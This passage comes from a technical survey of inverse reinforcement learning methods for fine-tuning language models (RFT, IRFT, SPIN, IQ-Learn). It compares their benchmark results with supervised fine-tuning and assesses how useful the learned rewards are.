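which is 79% when R/β = 2. The other two answers keep about 11% each (the paper's table doubles their share by mistake, so its probabilities add up to more than 1). The cap on the reward does all the work here. Without it, IRL would also go to 100%.

The first algorithm, reward-learning fine-tuning (RFT), alternates between fitting the reward and training the model to score higher on it. In the experiments, one pass through each stage was enough.

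Li and colleagues tested RFT with Pythia-1.4B as the policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model. They first fine-tuned the policy on the preferred answers in Anthropic's dialogue data, then used a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model to select the 10,000 best of these answers for further training. RFT's answers scored higher than those from more SFT on the same 10,000, but the scores came from the reward model used to select the data. The comparison was fair to both methods, but it measures how well they learned to produce answers that model scores highly, not answers people prefer.

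In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) develop the alternating approach further. They train the reward with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, marking the demonstration as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected.

In the earlier example, the model writes a polite email to a professor 20% of the time. If 65% of the demonstrations are polite, the loss is lowest when the polite email scores two points higher than the impolite one, because the reward is then the logarithm of how much more often each email appears in the demonstrations than in the model's answers. Optimising that reward with β = 1 gives a model that is polite 65% of the time. If we then collect new answers and refit the reward completely, the polite email's lead falls to zero, because the model's answers now match the demonstrations. As in GAIL, a perfectly trained comparison between expert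 and learner stops being informative once the learner matches the expert. A developer who wants to keep the reward should therefore choose carefully which round to take it from.

In their first experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to summarise Reddit posts. After SFT on 10,000 demonstrations, its summaries beat those of a 6.9-billion-parameter model in 24% of comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. Rounds of reward learning and PPO raised this to 33%. The reward also became better at predicting human comparisons that were not in its training data.

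This is a clear gain over the starting model, but the demonstrations came from the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which developers had already trained by RLHF on human comparisons. The experiment therefore tests how well a small model can imitate a large aligned one, not whether people's written answers can replace their comparisons.

### SPIN and the implicit reward

Training a separate reward model roughly doubles the work, so Li and colleagues also remove it in the way DPO does. They replace the reward by β log(π/π_ref), and the gradient becomes

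E[∇log π(y|x)] − E[∇log π(ỹ|x)]

The second term is zero on average if ỹ is sampled from the current model, because the probabilities of all answers always add up to 1. The rest is exactly the SFT gradient.

The practical algorithm, implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT), differs from SFT in two ways. It generates answers only occasionally, so most of the rejected answers come from an older copy of the model. It also applies a logistic loss to the difference between the two implicit rewards. The result is DPO with demonstrations as the preferred answers and the model's earlier answers as the rejected ones.

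Zixiang Chen and colleagues had developed almost the same algorithm in a different way in 2024. In their self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a model learns to distinguish human answers from those of its previous version, then becomes the opponent in the next round. Li and colleagues show that SPIN is the case of IRFT in which the model generates new answers once per round.

With unlimited data, we can work out where one round leads. If p(y) is the share of demonstrations that give answer y and q(y) the probability under the previous model, which also serves as the reference, the loss is lowest for

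π(y) ∝ q(y) (p(y)/q(y))^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is p, the target of SFT. With β = 0.5 it overshoots p, so the email writer's share of polite emails rises from 20% to 93%, although only 65% of the demonstrations are polite. At β = 1 the goal is the same as SFT's, so any advantage over SFT has to come from how training behaves with limited data.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on 50,000 dialogues from the UltraChat data set. The scores are averages over six benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter model had already been through SFT, and they gave it no further SFT, citing evidence that more would make it worse.

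| Method | Pythia-1.4B | Zephyr-7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 37.27 | – |
| SPIN, one round | 37.35 | 60.32 |
| SPIN, two rounds | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, best setting | 37.69 | 61.03 |

For the small model, no method made much difference. For the larger one, both methods gained about 1.5 points. IRFT's best setting beat SPIN by only 0.01 points, and its other three settings scored between 59.85 and 60.71. Generating answers more often does not seem to have helped. Li and colleagues describe their methods as a significant improvement over SFT. That is hard to see in this table, where the only direct comparison with SFT is a gain of 0.42 points for a model that is weak on all the tasks.

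Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with their own method, which has a separate reward model, on the same kind of data. They started from another SFT version of Mistral 7B. MT-Bench uses a language model to grade conversations out of 10, and RewardBench measures how often a reward ranks the better of two answers first. For SPIN, the last column uses the implicit reward.

| Model | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
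|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.37 | 55.9% |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.16 | 43.8% |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.29 | 38.9% |
| IRL with a reward model, round 1 | 6.33 | 68.5% |
| IRL with a reward model, round 2 | 6.60 | 69.8% |

On the six benchmarks, the IRL model's average rose from 60.03 to 62.76, while SPIN ended its second round at 59.84. These are the best results so far for learning a separate reward from demonstrations, but part of the gap comes from SPIN's poor second round, after which it scored 25% on school maths problems, compared with 40% for the starting model. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the second round had improved a very similar model, so SPIN may be sensitive to its settings. That makes its first round the fairer comparison, and the IRL model's lead over it on MT-Bench was only 0.17.

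### Inverse soft Q-learning for language models

Wulfmeier and colleagues avoid both the reward model and the need to generate answers. They use a version of IQ-Learn, whose objective is cloning with a penalty on large implied rewards:

loss = −log π(a|s) + λ ( V(s) + log π(a|s) − γV(s′) )²

The average is over the tokens of the demonstrations. The expression in brackets is the implied reward of a token, in units of the entropy weight. V(s) can be calculated from the logits. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary SFT.

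The penalty is zero when the implied reward is zero. If γ is 1 and every reward is zero, V is the logarithm of the number of ways to complete the text, like Z in the road network. Suppose there are four endings and three of them begin with the same token. V falls from log 4 to log 3 when the model writes that token, so the token's probability is 3/4. The penalty pulls the model towards spreading its probability over complete answers. An ordinary entropy bonus would push the two possible first tokens towards 50% each, regardless of what follows them.

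The researchers fine-tuned T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters to summarise news articles and solve school maths problems. They also fine-tuned a small PaLM 2 model on maths, Reddit summaries and a translation data set of 285 million examples. The new method did slightly better than SFT on every task, most clearly in maths. For PaLM 2, the advantage appeared mainly at low sampling temperatures, and SFT sometimes matched or beat the new method where accuracy was lower.

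The effect on diversity was larger. Wulfmeier and colleagues measured diversity by how much a model's answers resembled each other, and found that their method gave more varied answers at the same level of performance. Adding an entropy bonus to SFT also increased variety but lowered performance much more, and for the larger T5 models it ruined the summaries. Variety could help in later stages of training, since people can only compare answers that differ and reinforcement learning has to find better ones. The researchers did not test either benefit.

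SFT soon began to overfit on small subsets of the news data, but the new method did not. The new method's advantage was also larger for small data sets and long answers. Wulfmeier and colleagues connect these results with compounding errors, although a penalty that prevents overfitting would by itself explain the difference in overfitting.

The method adds much less time to each update than generating fresh answers would. For the smallest T5 model, one update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT, and for the largest it took 1,355, compared with 1,031. Generating fresh answers would have added 443 and 1,823 milliseconds, respectively. In runs that did generate them, accuracy in maths barely changed, but the answers became considerably more varied.

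Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried GAIL. Qingyang Wu, Lei Li and Zhou Yu had adapted it to text in 2021 as TextGAIL and reported an improvement over SFT. Wulfmeier's team could train T5 with GAIL only by starting from an SFT model and adding terms to the loss. With PaLM 2, they found it very hard to keep training stable.

### Whether the learned reward is useful by itself

If the aim is only a better model, a small gain over SFT may not justify the effort of learning a reward. A reward that developers can reuse would be a stronger reason to learn one, so the quality of these rewards matters.

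Wulfmeier and colleagues checked how well the implied rewards ranked a model's own answers. For Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between an answer's total reward and its word overlap with a human summary was 0.64. For translation, the correlation with a standard quality score was 0.43. The corresponding SFT correlations were all close to zero. These rewards came from the version that generates answers during training, and the correlations were not consistent without that generation. Part of the correlation for summaries may come from length, which can affect both the total reward and the overlap.

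For maths, the learned reward had a correlation of only 0.17 with whether the final answer was correct. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that the signal is hard to learn because correctness depends only on the last number, while the reward is spread over the whole solution. All these methods learned from worked solutions or dialogues without a program to check answers, and some solved a few more problems as a result. But a reward this weakly related to correctness would be a poor substitute for such a program in training reasoning.

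Zeng and colleagues' reward models had a harder test, because RewardBench contains other people's prompts and answers. The overall score rose from 56% to 70%, with gains from 37% to 80% on ordinary chat and from 74% to 88% on reasoning. But the safety score fell from 62% to 49%, no better than guessing. This is probably because the demonstrations were mostly helpful dialogues, so a reward trained to prefer them learned little about when to refuse.

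Comparisons could fill such gaps. Demonstrations and comparisons now train the reward with the same loss, so a developer can add the two together. A preference for a refusal over a dangerous answer would then supply what the dialogues left out. Wulfmeier et al. and Zeng et al. both propose combining IRL with RLHF in this general way, but neither paper tests it.

*Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead proposes separating reward learning from policy training. Developers could then inspect and correct the reward before training any model on it, and use it for several models. RFT's single pass through each stage is weak evidence that this can work. The main risk, as with Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent and T-REX, is that a reward finished before the policy starts learning has never been corrected on the behaviour the policy will discover.
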